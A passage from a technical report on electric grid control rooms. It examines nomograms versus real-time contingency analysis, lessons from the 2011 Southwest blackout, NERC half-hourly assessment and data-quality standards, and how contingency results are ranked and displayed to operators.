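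| Nomogram total (limit 1,000) | 1,040 | 920 |
| True share of A's flow that B would pick up | 60% | 90% |
| True flow on B if A tripped (MW) | 1,040 | 1,130 |
| True emergency rating of B that day (MW) | 1,100 | 1,000 |

On the cool evening, the nomogram's limit is too low. The total is 40 megawatts over it, but the line could safely take 1,100 megawatts because cold air carries heat away. An operator who followed the nomogram would have to reduce the flow on line B by 40 megawatts. If the replacement power cost $40 a megawatt-hour more, that would waste $1,600 an hour.

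The nomogram is unsafe when line C is out, because its 0.6 factor is correct only while C is in service. The operator sees a comfortable margin of 80 megawatts, but losing A would load B to 113 per cent of its rating. The meter readings and the arithmetic are correct, and the operator cannot tell from the two flows on the display that the factor has changed.

Engineers can fix this by preparing a second nomogram for use when C is out. CAISO does this for some outages, such as one during which imports to the San Diego area are limited to 2,408 megawatts. But the number of possible combinations of outages grows quickly. If 20 lines and generators could each affect the result, there are 20 ways for one to be out, 190 for two and 1,140 for three. A guide with a page for each would have 1,350 pages, while RTCA only has to analyse the combination that exists now.

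### Why a fixed limit appeals to operators

Engineers have time to examine an offline study, discard odd results and show it to neighbouring companies. In the west, a committee had to approve the seasonal path limits. Nobody has reviewed an RTCA result that is two minutes old. A fixed limit also stays the same between shifts, so operators can learn it and plan around it. In the example, an operator can apply the limit with two meter readings and one multiplication, even when the state estimator has failed.

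Some offline limits also cover dangers that ordinary contingency analysis leaves out. CAISO's market software can simulate the loss of a line, but its calculation checks only for overloads. Engineers account for voltage collapse and instability by giving the software a nomogram from a separate study, usually with both coefficients set to one.

Nomograms can include remedial action schemes. RTCA lacked these schemes, which gave western operators one of their clearest reasons to doubt it. CAISO describes two limits on the flow towards a group of transformers at Miguel, near San Diego. One varies with how much generation the scheme is ready to trip, and the other sets a ceiling. An operator who prefers a limit like this to an RTCA result that leaves out the scheme is using the better calculation.

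However, operators may also trust nomograms more than they should. An error in RTCA's model may show up as a false violation that operators can see, whereas a wrong coefficient in a nomogram produces nothing that looks wrong until a line trips. The coefficient also comes from a network model, often a less detailed one than RTCA's. So an operator who abandons RTCA because of a bad model may be switching to another model whose faults are harder to see.

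### The Arizona manual

When the loss of its Hassayampa–North Gila line started the 2011 blackout, Arizona Public Service (APS) had no working state estimator or RTCA, and it ran no next-day studies. For the four rated paths on its system, its operators used a manual that engineers wrote once a year and usually updated several times. The manual covered only 345- and 500-kilovolt equipment. For each combination of failures it listed, operators could look up the new path limit and what else to do. For the rest of the network, APS relied on its summer and winter studies.

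APS maintained that this was enough because the studies included the most severe contingencies on its system. But the severity of a contingency depends on what else is out of service. The same line had tripped harmlessly in July, but neither the manual nor the seasonal studies had covered its loss combined with the generator outages of 8 September. APS told the official inquiry that market rules made it hard to get outage information from other companies. Its operators could have asked an engineer or the reliability coordinator (RC) for a study of current conditions, but they usually relied on the manual.

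RTCA would have let APS study the loss of the line under actual conditions, as the inquiry concluded. But it would have shown the overloads on the Imperial Irrigation District's (IID's) transformers only if APS's model had included IID's 92-kilovolt network and received live data from it.

The approved path limits didn't prevent the blackout either. WIEB (2015), a paper for the Western Interstate Energy Board, notes that every path was within its limit when the cascade began. The inquiry found that the limits for the Arizona line and for a path into San Diego from the north were invalid that day, because the studies had not properly accounted for automatic protection. The regional groups had also studied their paths separately, with the Arizona line in one group's area and IID's transformers in another's. Nobody had run a combined study that would have shown power moving from the line to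 the transformers. Gerry Cauley, the head of NERC, later wrote to the western grid's coordinating council about using RTCA to make operating limits more accurate.

Next-day studies could miss dangers. The reliability coordinator's study for 8 September didn't show that losing the Arizona line would push IID's transformers to their trip point. It relied on schedules of power trades between areas, which most companies submitted once, at ten o'clock the previous morning. After the blackout, the coordinator reran the study with the actual trades, and that change alone was enough to show the transformers going past their trip point.

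IID's policy was to run a new study for each day, but between April and October 2011 it ran no more than two a week on average. On other days, its staff put the new weather and demand forecasts into the daily document but referred to an older study for the results. They appear to have done this for 8 September. IID's reviewers didn't notice that the results didn't match the forecasts, and an operator reading the document would have had little reason to suspect that the analysis was old.

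### A second opinion or an old habit

CAISO now treats many of its offline limits as "control points", megawatt guidelines that indicate when an overload may appear in real-time analysis. Exceeding one doesn't necessarily mean the grid has exceeded a system operating limit, so operators check the result in RTCA before they act. On the cool evening in the example, RTCA with the correct rating would show that losing A would load B to about 95 per cent, so the operator could leave the flows alone.

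That check only catches nomograms that are too cautious. With line C out, the flows would stay inside the nomogram and nothing would prompt the operator to consult RTCA. CAISO's operators therefore monitor RTCA as well as the control points. However, RTCA can't show that it is safe to exceed stability limits, because it doesn't simulate instability.

An operator can also use a guide to check RTCA. Suppose RTCA predicts 113 per cent loading on line B, while the nomogram shows 80 megawatts to spare. The operator should first compare the outages the study assumed with those on the grid now. If line C is out but the study assumed it was in service, the guide doesn't apply and the RTCA result is probably right. If the outages match, the cause may be a wrong rating or a missing scheme in RTCA, and an engineer should investigate. Until the cause is known, operators should work to the more restrictive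 result.

This selective use is sound because the operator has a specific reason for preferring one result and can check whether the reason still holds. It becomes a habit when people forget the reason. For example, a shift supervisor may tell operators in January to use the guide for line B because RTCA leaves out a scheme. Engineers add the scheme to RTCA in March, but in June the operators are still using the guide and teaching new recruits to do the same. A simple precaution would be to write the reason next to the instruction and make whoever fixes the model responsible for withdrawing the instruction.

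Bad operating practices can last because they usually do no harm. Waiting for a transformer to fail, as IID did, would have worked on most days that summer, and APS's manual was probably adequate on ordinary days. Months of uneventful operation were therefore little evidence of how either method would perform on an unusual day.

### When tools or data fail

FERC (2021), summarizing the joint review of nine control rooms, reports that duplicate systems and data sources had prepared the control rooms for limited problems. They still needed to develop other data sources, tools and methods of analysis for the rare cases in which they lost a great deal of live data, or lost their main analysis tools for more than two hours.

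Reportable outages of control-room software last 77 minutes on average. If their lengths above the 30-minute reporting threshold follow an exponential distribution, about one in seven would last more than two hours, or roughly six of the 42 in 2024.

An alternative assessment is another way to work out whether the grid is secure when the usual tools fail. Operators need one quickly because they must still assess the grid every 30 minutes. The NERC-endorsed guidance *Real-time Assessment* (2017) lists options according to what has been lost.

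| What has failed | What operators can do |
|---|---|
| Analysis tools, with field data still arriving | Use the RC's results; run an offline study that matches current readings; apply distribution factors; compare conditions with the next-day study |
| Some field data, with analysis tools still solving | Let the state estimator fill the gaps; get missing readings by phone |
| Some field data and the analysis tools | Use the RC's results; run an offline study with readings from staff or neighbours |
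| All field data and the analysis tools | Use the RC's results; send staff to important substations to report readings; use phasor data; update an offline study as far as possible |

The guidance also lets companies use earlier RTCA results if nothing significant has changed, but they must define both "significant" and how long a result stays usable. A time limit alone would not be enough. In 2003, MISO's last good contingency analysis before the long gap was 24 minutes old when the Eastlake 5 generator tripped, so it would still have met a 30-minute limit. NERC likewise lets companies use offline limits in place of live analysis only if they have procedures for updating them as conditions change.

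Calhoun and Thiry, whose slides present the 2021 review, advise companies to decide in advance when to switch to the alternative, such as after 10 or 15 minutes. Without such a rule, people may keep hoping that the next run will solve. If RTCA last ran at noon and operators wait until 12:25 to give up on it, they have only five minutes to complete another assessment by 12:30. With a 15-minute rule, they would have 15 minutes. Calhoun and Thiry also raise the harder question of when operators should stop relying on a state estimator that is still producing solutions from bad or stale data, but their slides don't give a threshold.

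When a transmission operator (TOP) loses its own analysis, the reliability coordinator's (RC's) results are the most convenient substitute, provided the RC can still monitor the TOP's grid. The RC's programs can keep using the same measurements if only the TOP's analysis tools fail, but the RC may lose those measurements too if the TOP's data system fails. Calhoun and Thiry therefore ask companies what would happen if the data links failed, and whether neighbours understand what to do when called. The Western Area Power Administration's Lower Colorado office made no such call in 2011.

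The slides recommend training operators on the offline tools and holding drills of the whole plan. Operators will get little practice otherwise. If a control room has a reportable loss of its state estimator or RTCA once every seven or eight years, and five crews share the shifts, each crew would face one about once every 35 to 40 years.

Neither FERC's summary nor the slides report how well operators performed when they had to use an alternative. The nine organisations made up less than 5% of the continent's RCs and TOPs, so the finding that they were ready for minor failures may not apply to smaller companies.

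### Limits that change every few minutes

Larger control rooms now calculate many limits in real time. At RC West, CAISO runs a voltage-stability program every five minutes and a transient-stability program every 15. A voltage-stability program typically starts from the latest state estimate and raises the flow across an interface in steps, testing the listed contingencies at each one. The limit is the highest flow at which the grid would survive them all, and the margin is the difference between that limit and the present flow.

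This can catch dangerous conditions that a seasonal study missed, and it can also make better use of the lines. CAISO gives a range of 1,700 to 2,100 megawatts for one import limit that protects against voltage collapse around San Diego. A fixed limit would have to be 1,700 megawatts to be safe throughout that range, which would waste up to 400 megawatts when conditions were good. NASPI's slides make a similar case for dynamic path ratings and add that they suit the variable output of renewable plants.

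Engineers still do part of the work offline. The stability programs at RC West examine only limitations that engineers identified beforehand, so they could miss a dangerous flow through a part of the grid that nobody thought to study. CAISO also keeps fixed stability limits from planning studies for some interfaces, and checks the limits that affect several transmission operators.

Dynamic limits also lack some of what operators like about fixed ones. Suppose the flow on an interface is 1,850 megawatts and the limit falls from 2,000 to 1,700 between one run and the next. The grid may have become weaker, or the state estimator may have misread a switch position. Operators don't have to work out which when the limit is fixed. If the estimator fails, the dynamic limits are lost too, and operators must rely on fixed limits that they no longer use every day.

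## What the rules require, and whether a mandate produces trust

Since April 2017, North American control rooms have had to assess the security of their grids at least every 30 minutes. No rule requires them to use a state estimator or real-time contingency analysis (RTCA) for this, although a NERC task force had wanted to make both mandatory. A mandate might increase trust by making operators use the software until they came to believe its results, or by making companies improve it until the results were reliable.

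### An assessment every half hour

NERC's *Compliance Implementation Guidance Real-time Assessment* (2017) gives the official definition of a Real-time Assessment as "an evaluation of system conditions using Real-time data". The assessment must cover both the present state of the grid and the state that would follow a contingency. It must account for load, generation, power trades with neighbours, equipment ratings, out-of-service lines and generators, phase-angle limits, and the known status of remedial action schemes.

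NERC's standard for transmission operators (TOPs), *TOP-001-6 Transmission Operations*, requires each TOP to ensure that an assessment happens at least every 30 minutes, and to start its operating plan if the assessment identifies an exceeded system operating limit (SOL). If two limits differ, the TOP must use the more restrictive one. Its control-room operators must have the authority to approve planned maintenance on their monitoring and analysis tools, so a software team can't take RTCA down for an upgrade without their approval.

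A TOP must also tell its reliability coordinator (RC) and affected neighbours about any unplanned loss of these tools that lasts 30 minutes or more. In 2011, the Western Area Power Administration's Lower Colorado office went almost an hour and a half without a state estimator and told nobody, which would now break that rule.

Another standard, IRO-008, places the same half-hourly duty on RCs. The regulator approved the two duties together in FERC's *Order No. 817* (2015).

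The 30-minute rule sensibly limits how long operators go without an assessment, but meeting it is weak evidence that the software is dependable. A control room that runs RTCA every five minutes makes 288 runs a day. If only every sixth run solved, it would still have a result every 30 minutes, with a success rate of 17 per cent. But if six runs in a row failed and the other 282 solved, the gap between good results would be 35 minutes, and the control room would need another method of assessment to avoid a violation, despite a success rate of 98 per cent.

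*Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026), a Texas RE presentation from August, lists the standards due to take effect in coming years. None of them replaces TOP-001, IRO-008 or the two standards on the quality of assessments, TOP-010 and IRO-018. Most of the related changes concern data. For example, NERC's *TOP-003-7 Transmission Operator and Balancing Authority Data and Information Specification and Collection* (2024), under which TOPs specify the data they need for their assessments, took effect in October 2026. Its successor is due in April 2029. In July 2026 FERC also ordered NERC to write and submit standards for data centres and other computational loads by the end of the year. Alberta will adopt its own version of TOP-001-6 in January 2028, according to *Transmission Operations TOP-001-AB-6*, from the province's system operator, AESO.

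### Rules about quality

A company could meet the half-hourly duty with poor data or a poor solution. TOP-010 (for transmission operators and balancing authorities) and IRO-018 (for reliability coordinators) therefore require each company to write and follow a procedure for the quality of its real-time data. The procedure must include criteria for judging quality, a way to show it to control-room operators, and steps for dealing with problems. Transmission operators and reliability coordinators need a similar procedure for the quality of their analysis.

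The standards let each company set its own criteria. NERC's *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation for Approval* (2016) gives examples. A company might treat a reading as suspect if it falls outside a plausible range, has stopped updating, or was entered by hand. For analysis, it might check the solution's tolerances, the solution's agreement with live data, or how many of the full set of contingencies were analysed.

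Counting contingencies would have exposed the half-empty list that NERC described in 2018. But NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) does not include that check in its examples and mentions convergence instead. Convergence is a much weaker test, since a state estimator can converge on a wrong answer. Companies can count their contingencies, but they are not required to.

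TOP-010 and IRO-018 also require a monitor that warns operators when their alarm software fails. FirstEnergy's operators had no such warning in 2003 and took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. The simplest kind of monitor checks for a regular "heartbeat" signal from the alarm software and warns operators when the signal stops. A draft of IRO-018 called for an "independent" monitor. The final version allows one inside the same system, provided it doesn't fail when the alarm software does, according to the supporting notes in NERC's *Revisions to the Violation Risk Factors for Reliability Standards IRO-018-1 and TOP-010-1* (2016).

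Each requirement has a risk factor, which helps determine the sanction for breaking it. NERC proposed "medium" for every requirement in the two standards. FERC's *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standards* (2016) accepted the standards but raised the factor for data quality to "high" and left the factor for the quality of analysis at "medium". That ranking is questionable, because analysis can be badly wrong even when every reading is right, as in the three-bus example.

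RCs also have to keep evidence about the quality of their analysis for only 30 days, while they must keep most evidence about data quality for the current and previous calendar years. An enforcement body can ask for other proof of compliance for the whole period since the last audit, but by then it may be hard to reconstruct what an operator saw on a particular night.

### Tools or capabilities

The inquiry into the 2003 blackout urged NERC to "evaluate and adopt better real-time tools". In 2007 FERC's Order No. 693, which made the first set of reliability standards mandatory, directed NERC to require a minimum set of tools for reliability coordinators. FERC then clarified that it wanted a requirement that "identifies capabilities, not actual tools or products", because a particular product could become obsolete as technology improves.

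In 2008, NERC's task force took a firmer line, recommending that the standards mandate all five tools on its minimum list, including the state estimator and contingency analysis, and set minimum levels of availability for several of them. FERC's worry about obsolete products applied only partly to this proposal, because it would have tied companies to a method that might be replaced by a better one, but not to a particular vendor.

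A NERC study group reviewed the task force's 40 recommendations over three days in April 2009. The group decided to emphasise functionality and not to cite specific tools, according to NERC's *Meeting Agenda for Project 2009-02 Real-time Best Practices Standards Study Group* (2009). It wanted to leave room for innovation and thought that any mandate would have to account for a company's size.

The study group's proposal drew 42 sets of comments from people at more than 60 companies. NERC published them with its replies in *Consideration of Comments on Project 2009-02*. Most commenters agreed that a standard should specify what companies must achieve and let them choose the method. They disagreed about whether writing such a standard was possible or necessary.

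Cost worried the smaller companies most. The city of Tallahassee thought full analysis would be "overkill" for a small area fed by a couple of lines, and wanted the requirement to start with RCs. Oncor, a Texas transmission company, expected the costs for small companies to far exceed the benefits. But a group of Florida municipal utilities thought small systems could easily meet a functional standard without expensive software, as long as it didn't prescribe the method.

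A committee representing the large grid operators warned that if NERC set performance measures for tools, companies would treat meeting them as a goal in itself. A company could keep its grid reliable with backup methods and still face a penalty because its main tool was down. NERC answered that it needed to measure availability because losing a function could leave operators without an adequate picture of the grid.

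The Ontario utility Hydro One supported the project. Its representative had seen "extreme variances" in tools between control centres, and said the lack of standards let some companies cut corners.

Several companies, including American Electric Power and Duke Energy, preferred to cover tools through certification, the process by which NERC checks that an organisation is fit to operate. NERC replied that certification happens once and shows only what a company had at the time. CenterPoint Energy, which also favoured certification, pointed out that FirstEnergy had state estimation and contingency analysis tools in 2003 but had not used them to assess its grid. That example weakens the case for both certification and a tool mandate, because a company can pass an inspection with software its operators don't use.

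Tallahassee also made the best argument for naming the tools. It said that if NERC wanted a company to have a contingency analysis program, NERC should say so. Otherwise compliance would become "a guessing game", and companies would learn that they had guessed wrong only when an auditor arrived. NERC replied that there were several ways to achieve the result. When another company raised the same worry about audits, NERC said that auditors could enforce only what a standard's requirements contained. This protects companies from an auditor's private preferences, but it also means that an auditor can do little about a crude method that the standard permits.

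NERC paused the project in early 2011 to work on other standards. In 2013 a panel of experts recommended resuming it, and in NERC's *Standards Authorization Request Justification* (2015) a new drafting team ruled out prescribing specific tools. By the time NERC submitted TOP-010 and IRO-018 to FERC in 2016, Order 817 had approved the duty to carry out an assessment every half hour and a revised definition of that assessment. The drafting team argued that the duty and the definition let each company work out which tools it needed. NERC used similar reasoning to avoid a separate rule on voltage stability, for which Order 693 had called for online analysis wherever it was commercially available.

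For a large company, requiring a capability differs less from requiring a tool than the dispute suggests. Analysing 9,000 contingencies in 30 minutes means getting through five every second, which no team of engineers could do by hand, so in practice the rule requires automatic contingency analysis of such a company without naming it. The rule permits a company with a handful of lines to use a much simpler calculation, which seems right if the calculation includes the neighbouring lines that matter. The difficult cases are companies in between, such as the Imperial Irrigation District (IID), whose grid was modest in size but important to the grids around it.

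### Proving an assessment when the estimator has failed

NERC's guidance on the half-hourly assessment contains examples of acceptable methods and evidence. Companies don't have to follow these examples, but enforcement staff defer to them, so a company that follows them can be reasonably sure of passing.

Suppose a TOP's RTCA last solved at 14:00 and its state estimator then fails. The TOP must complete another assessment by 14:30. At 14:12 its operator phones the RC, whose software is still solving and represents the TOP's grid accurately. The RC's operator checks the results for that area at 14:20 and again at 14:45, and reports any violations. The TOP's operator watches the SCADA alarms for trouble that has already happened. The TOP's RTCA solves again at 15:05, so the longest gap between assessments is 25 minutes.

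The TOP could show compliance with the log of the software failure, recordings of the calls, its alarm log, and the RC's record of the two assessments. If the RC hadn't been able to help, an engineer could have run an offline study. The TOP would then need to keep the saved case and show that it matched grid conditions at the time.

A company that loses its whole energy management system has two hours to bring its backup arrangements fully into operation, but the guidance still expects it to show an assessment every 30 minutes during the switch.

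A company that relies on a third party for its assessments has to make sure its own operators see the results or hear about problems. Otherwise, it could document every assessment without the results reaching anyone able to switch a line.

When the software is working, compliance takes much less effort. A log showing valid RTCA solutions at least every 30 minutes is enough evidence for that part of the assessment. NERC also accepts the absence of "RTCA unavailable" alarms as evidence that RTCA was available. The same kind of inference from an absence of alarms misled FirstEnergy. The later requirement for an alarm monitor makes the inference safer, provided the monitor also covers the alarm that reports the loss of RTCA.

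### Running, reading and acting

ReliabilityFirst is one of the regional bodies that enforce the standards. Its advice in *Documenting Real-time Assessment Internal Controls* (2020) describes a Real-time Assessment as a "(human) assessment" of what RTCA and the state estimator provide. This is a good reading of the definition, since a list of violations is not an evaluation until someone has looked at it. But the easiest evidence to collect comes from the computer and shows only that the software ran.

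| Step | What the rules demand | Usual evidence | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the analysis | An assessment at least every 30 minutes | Log of valid solutions | The solution is wrong |
| Reading the result | An evaluation, with no test of whether anyone looked | Checklist or operator's log | The operator ticks the box without studying the screen |
| Believing it | Nothing | None | The operator expects the result to be false |
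| Acting on it | Start the operating plan; use the more restrictive limit | Log of the actions taken | The plan is too slow |

IID's unseen warning in 2011 shows that one of these steps can happen without the others. If IID's RTCA was solving at least every half hour that afternoon, its logs would have largely satisfied today's rule on assessments.

The rule on acting, which requires a TOP to start its operating plan when an assessment identifies an exceeded limit, would have been more useful. IID might have argued that nobody had identified anything because the operator never saw the result, but that would be a poor defence if an assessment is supposed to include a human evaluation. However, IID's plan was too slow to work, and requiring IID to start it promptly wouldn't have made it faster. TOPs must now use their RC's methodology to decide when they have exceeded a limit. The RC's standards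 for an acceptable plan, such as CAISO's refusal to allow slow ones, probably do more to prevent a repeat than the half-hourly assessment does.

The 2008 task force recommended developing compliance measures to verify that operators used their wide-area displays. The study group passed this on to whoever took up the mandatory tools, and neither TOP-010 nor IRO-018 contains such a measure. A good one would be hard to write. A computer can record that an operator opened a page, but an operator who knows about the record could open the page every half hour and learn nothing from it.

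A mandate could still build trust by making operators familiar with the tool, but the operators in the western interviews who ignored RTCA distrusted it because of their experience with it. More use of the same model would have given them more reasons to doubt it. Even when a model is good, daily use does little to correct an unfairly low opinion of it, because few warnings are ever tested.

More plausibly, the rules build trust by improving the analysis. A company that must write down what counts as a good solution, and show its staff when a solution falls short, has a reason to fix its model. Operators who can see the quality of each run can calibrate their trust, believing the good runs and checking the bad ones.

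How well this works depends on the thresholds companies choose. Suppose that in a day of 288 runs, the largest mismatch between the estimate and the meters is below 10 megawatts in 200 runs, between 10 and 50 in 80, and above 50 in eight. A company with a threshold of 10 megawatts would warn its operators about 88 runs, while one with a threshold of 50 would warn them about only eight. Both companies can comply because both have a criterion. But the second company's operators would see 80 doubtful results marked as good, and if they later caught one of these errors, they might reasonably stop believing the quality indicator too.

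The half-hourly deadline also gives companies an incentive to choose the looser threshold. A poor solution that passes the company's test can count towards an assessment, but if a run fails the test, staff have to find an alternative before the 30 minutes are up. The large grid operators warned of a similar effect in 2009, but they were objecting to minimum availability figures, which the final standards left out. There is no documented case of a company loosening a threshold for this reason.

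The penalty scale doesn't discourage it. If an RC's procedure for the quality of analysis lacks one of its three elements (criteria, indications and corrective actions), NERC rates the violation as moderate. Lacking two makes it high, and lacking all three, or not implementing a procedure, makes it severe. The scale doesn't measure how wrong the analysis was or how long operators worked from it. An RC could therefore commit a severe violation despite having an excellent state estimator, simply because it had no written procedure. If it had a complete procedure with lax thresholds, it would have committed no violation.

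There is little evidence on whether operators trust RTCA more since the mandate. Whitely and colleagues published their interviews in 2013, four years before the half-hourly duty began, so the interviews provide only a baseline. NERC's figures on control-room software outages show that the tools are nearly always running, which is the step the rules already cover best. Repeating the interviews at the same 11 organisations would be a much better test, especially if the researchers also recorded which companies had corrected their models.

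Control-room logs are also poor evidence of whether operators trust RTCA. Operators must work to the more restrictive limit even when they don't believe it, so they may respond promptly to RTCA without trusting it.

European law is more specific about the method. The European Union's 2017 guideline on operating transmission systems requires each operator to perform a contingency analysis at least every 15 minutes, twice as often as the North American assessment. Had that rule applied in 2006, E.ON Netz's staff would not have been free to skip the N-1 analysis.

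## Presenting results so that operators act on them

Companies have to analyse contingencies on a schedule, but they largely choose how to present the results to operators. Operators may not use a correct prediction if they can't quickly tell what it means or what to do about it.

### From cues to an action script

Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) explain operators' choices with recognition-primed decision making, Gary Klein's model of how firefighters decide. In the version Anderson and colleagues describe, cues such as an alarm, a meter reading or a contingency result remind the operator of a story pattern, a familiar account of what has happened and what is likely to follow. The operator tests the story by simulation, partly in the head and partly with real-time contingency analysis (RTCA), and then settles on an action script, a series of steps to deal with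 the problem. If there is time, the operator tries the script in a study program first.

On the Seattle–Renton lines, the cues were two thick green bars and one line drawn in white, which meant it was out of service. The story was that two lines were carrying the load of three. The operator simulated a failure by adding 70 to 70, checked the answer in RTCA, and could then write a script for moving the power elsewhere.

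A table of violations fits this process badly because it gives the operator a result without showing its cause. *Experimental Evaluation of Electric Power Grid Visualization Tools in the EIOC* (Greitzer, Dauenhauer and colleagues, 2009) uses an invented training grid in which two lines between Crawford and Oakdale are out of service. The worst contingency is the loss of both lines from Farlie to Grange, which would load the line from Baker to Amus to 170 per cent of its limit. A table would show the names and the percentage, but not that about half of the lost flow would go through Doyle, Crawford and Baker to reach customers in the north-east. An operator who can see that route can also see a remedy, which is to lower the output at Farlie and start the plant at Grange, because Grange can supply the north-east over lightly loaded lines.

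Contingency programs don't generally store every flow for every case, so the operator may not be able to look up the route afterwards. Operators can also think of an action in seconds, but RTCA runs every few minutes, so an operator who wants to try moving 200 megawatts and then 300 has to wait or switch to another program. Greitzer and colleagues argue that contingency analysis should respond within seconds, so that operators can use it while they think.

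Engineers have the same trouble with tables. *Visualization Methods for Quickly Understanding the Evolution of Power Flow Constraints* (Anselmo, 2023) describes large contingency tables as laborious to absorb and says it is hard to connect related results in them. But tables give exact figures, and an operator can work through them one violation at a time, which suits a validation procedure like CAISO's.

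### Putting the worst first

The participants in PNNL's experiment asked for a ranked list, with the five worst contingencies in a menu. A ranking needs a measure of severity, and a common one is the performance index

PI = Σ wₖ (Pₖ / Lₖ)^α

where Pₖ is the predicted flow on line k, Lₖ is its limit, wₖ is a weight for the line's importance, and α is an exponent greater than 1. Squaring the loadings makes heavily loaded lines count for more, but often not by enough. Suppose one contingency would leave ten lines at 90 per cent of their limits, which breaks no limit. Another would leave one line at 130 per cent and nine at 50. With equal weights, the index comes out as follows.

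| Exponent α | Ten lines at 90% | One line at 130%, nine at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 4.3 | 8.2 |

With an exponent of 2, the harmless contingency ranks far above the harmful one, an error engineers call masking. A higher exponent prevents this in the example, but Ozdemir and Singh (2001), in *Fuzzy logic based MW contingency ranking against masking problem*, explain that engineers prefer low exponents because they are easier to compute. A higher exponent also makes the index more sharply curved, and therefore harder to estimate without solving the case in full. Gossman, in *A new proposed method of contingency ranking*, attributes some wrong rankings to highly nonlinear indices.

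Engineers developed such indices mainly to choose which contingencies to solve in full. Once RTCA has solved them all, the display can instead sort them by the highest predicted loading. But a contingency that would push one minor line to 131 per cent would then rank above one that would push twelve major lines to 128 per cent.

Recent papers combine several measures of a contingency's severity into one score. *Severity-Aware Minimum Security Sets for Accelerated Preventive SCOPF Using Machine Learning* (2026) takes a weighted total of measures that include the number of violations, their sum and the largest one. *Data-Optimized Contingency Screening* (2026) adds an index of line flows to an index of voltages. A single score helps a computer choose which cases to study further, but an operator would learn more from separate columns, since a total could rank a dangerous voltage below several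 slight overloads.

Severity also depends on how long the operator would have to respond. A line at 140 per cent that can carry the load for 15 minutes is less urgent than a transformer at 130 per cent that would disconnect at once. Engineers would have to add protection settings to the contingency display to sort results by response time.

Grouping can shorten the list further, because many violations may have one cause. On the Delmarva Peninsula in July 1999, the loss of one 85-megawatt generator set off about 85 low-voltage alarms within two minutes, according to Overbye, Wiegmann and colleagues (2003), in *Human Factors Aspects of Power System Voltage Contour Visualizations*. In PNNL's training grid, several contingencies were harmful mainly because the Crawford–Oakdale outage had restricted supply to the north-east. An operator who saw them under one heading could look for one action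 to relieve them all. But a heading can hide a new violation that the software has put in the wrong group, so the display should mark any group that gains a member.

### Maps and tables

*Human Factors Analysis of Power System Visualizations* (Overbye, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2001) tested three ways of displaying voltages. Thirty engineering students at the University of Illinois monitored a simulated grid with 30 buses. After each failure, they had to acknowledge every low voltage, then correct the problem by switching in the nearest capacitor. One group saw a table, another saw a one-line diagram (a schematic map of the grid) with the voltages written on it, and a third saw the same diagram with coloured contours like those on a weather map.

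The students with the table acknowledged the low voltages fastest, by less than a second. They then took almost three times as long as the others to correct the voltages, and switched in more capacitors than they needed. The task favoured the diagrams, since the right capacitor was always the nearest one and the table group had only a paper diagram taped to the desk. But real operators also need to know what is near what, so the result probably holds for them to some degree.

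The 2003 experiment tested 43 students on a larger grid, with 118 buses, and compared numbers, contours and both together on a one-line diagram. When many voltages were low, students who saw only contours found the worst one in less than half the time it took students who saw only numbers. The students with only numbers corrected the voltages faster, partly because the contours covered some of the capacitors. Students who saw both sometimes did worse than those who saw either alone. Overbye and colleagues suggest using contours on an overview of the whole system and leaving them off the detailed diagrams where operators do the switching.

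Contours performed less well in a later study of professionals. *Reevaluating Contour Visualizations for Power Systems Data* (2023) compared contour maps with maps that used glyphs, a separate mark for each bus. Thirty power system research engineers looked for abnormal values on both. The contours did not show some of the extreme values, which made abnormal buses harder to identify, and the engineers were less confident in their answers. The result may differ from the 2003 one because the students saw contours only around buses that had broken a limit, so healthy neighbours could not blend in with them and hide the problem.

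Maps can also show operators what they could use to fix a problem. In *Human Factors Aspects of Three-Dimensional Visualization of Power System Information*, Wiegmann, Overbye and colleagues (2006) drew generators as thermometers, with one colour for present output and another for remaining reserve. An operator could see which plants near an overloaded line had room to produce more.

RTCA's results are harder to map than the voltages in the student experiments. The students saw one state of the grid after a failure, whereas RTCA predicts a different state for each of thousands of possible failures. A designer has to show one predicted state at a time, which hides the rest, or combine them on one map, which can make it unclear which failure causes which overload.

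### Seven operators and a graphical tool

PNNL's Graphical Contingency Analysis (GCA) tool shows harmful single and double contingencies on a coloured map. In August 2009, Greitzer and colleagues tested it with seven professionals from three utilities in Washington State. All had experience of balancing generation and load, and five had worked in transmission operations. One group had GCA, and the control group had an ordinary table of contingencies. Both groups could run the training grid in a simulator and had to explain their thinking aloud. No equipment failed during the exercise, so participants had to discover for themselves that the grid was not secure.

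Two experts from utilities in the region studied the recordings and follow-up interviews. They rated how well and how quickly each participant recognised the situation, found the cues, built a story of events and chose the actions. Median ratings were lower with GCA in all four areas, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. One expert rated the control group higher at recognising the situation, but this difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level and did not appear in the other expert's ratings.

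The experiment was too small to give a clear answer. The most even split of seven people is into groups of three and four, and there are 35 ways to do that. Even if everyone in one group had outscored everyone in the other, the probability of such a result by chance would be 2 in 35, or 5.7 per cent, in an exact two-sided test, which is above the usual 5 per cent threshold.

Greitzer and colleagues partly blame the disappointing ratings on a lack of training. Some participants had never worked with contingency analysis, so the experiment mostly compared an unfamiliar map with an unfamiliar table. It therefore can't show how a map would affect operators who know RTCA well and no longer trust it. Participants also behaved as they would in a drill, where they expect a problem, and some may have acted sooner than they would in a real control room.

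Two of the sessions are more informative than the ratings. In one, a GCA user worked out how to use the tool, identified the worst contingency and spent most of the session on it. The participant cut the output at Farlie from 900 to 600 megawatts, raised Doyle from 357 to 550 and imported 300 megawatts. After these changes, the loss of the Farlie–Grange lines would still have loaded Baker–Amus to 150 per cent, and there was a new overload of about 130 per cent elsewhere. The participant had avoided starting gas turbines that would have helped, because starting them had always led to questions in the past.

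A participant in the control group opened the table, closed it within seconds and later said it was hard to know what it meant. This participant instead traced the flows on the system map, drew on earlier experience with the same training grid, and prepared for the loss of a power station. These actions left the grid more secure than anyone else's, even against the contingency the participant had not identified. They included cutting off some customers, which the participant later thought had been premature.

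Knowledge of the grid and willingness to start a turbine evidently mattered at least as much as recognising the worst contingency, and showing the violations more clearly does not provide either.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Changing the game in electric power operation* claims that GCA "significantly improves" operators' ability to turn data into decisions, a claim that the 2009 experiment doesn't support. *Contingency Visualization for Real-Time Decision Support in Grid Operation*, a 2011 paper from the laboratory, reports that a comparative assessment by operators in a training class for the western grid supported the approach. That is some evidence for the tool, but an independent test with trained users would be much stronger evidence.

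### Changes, sounds and doubtful data

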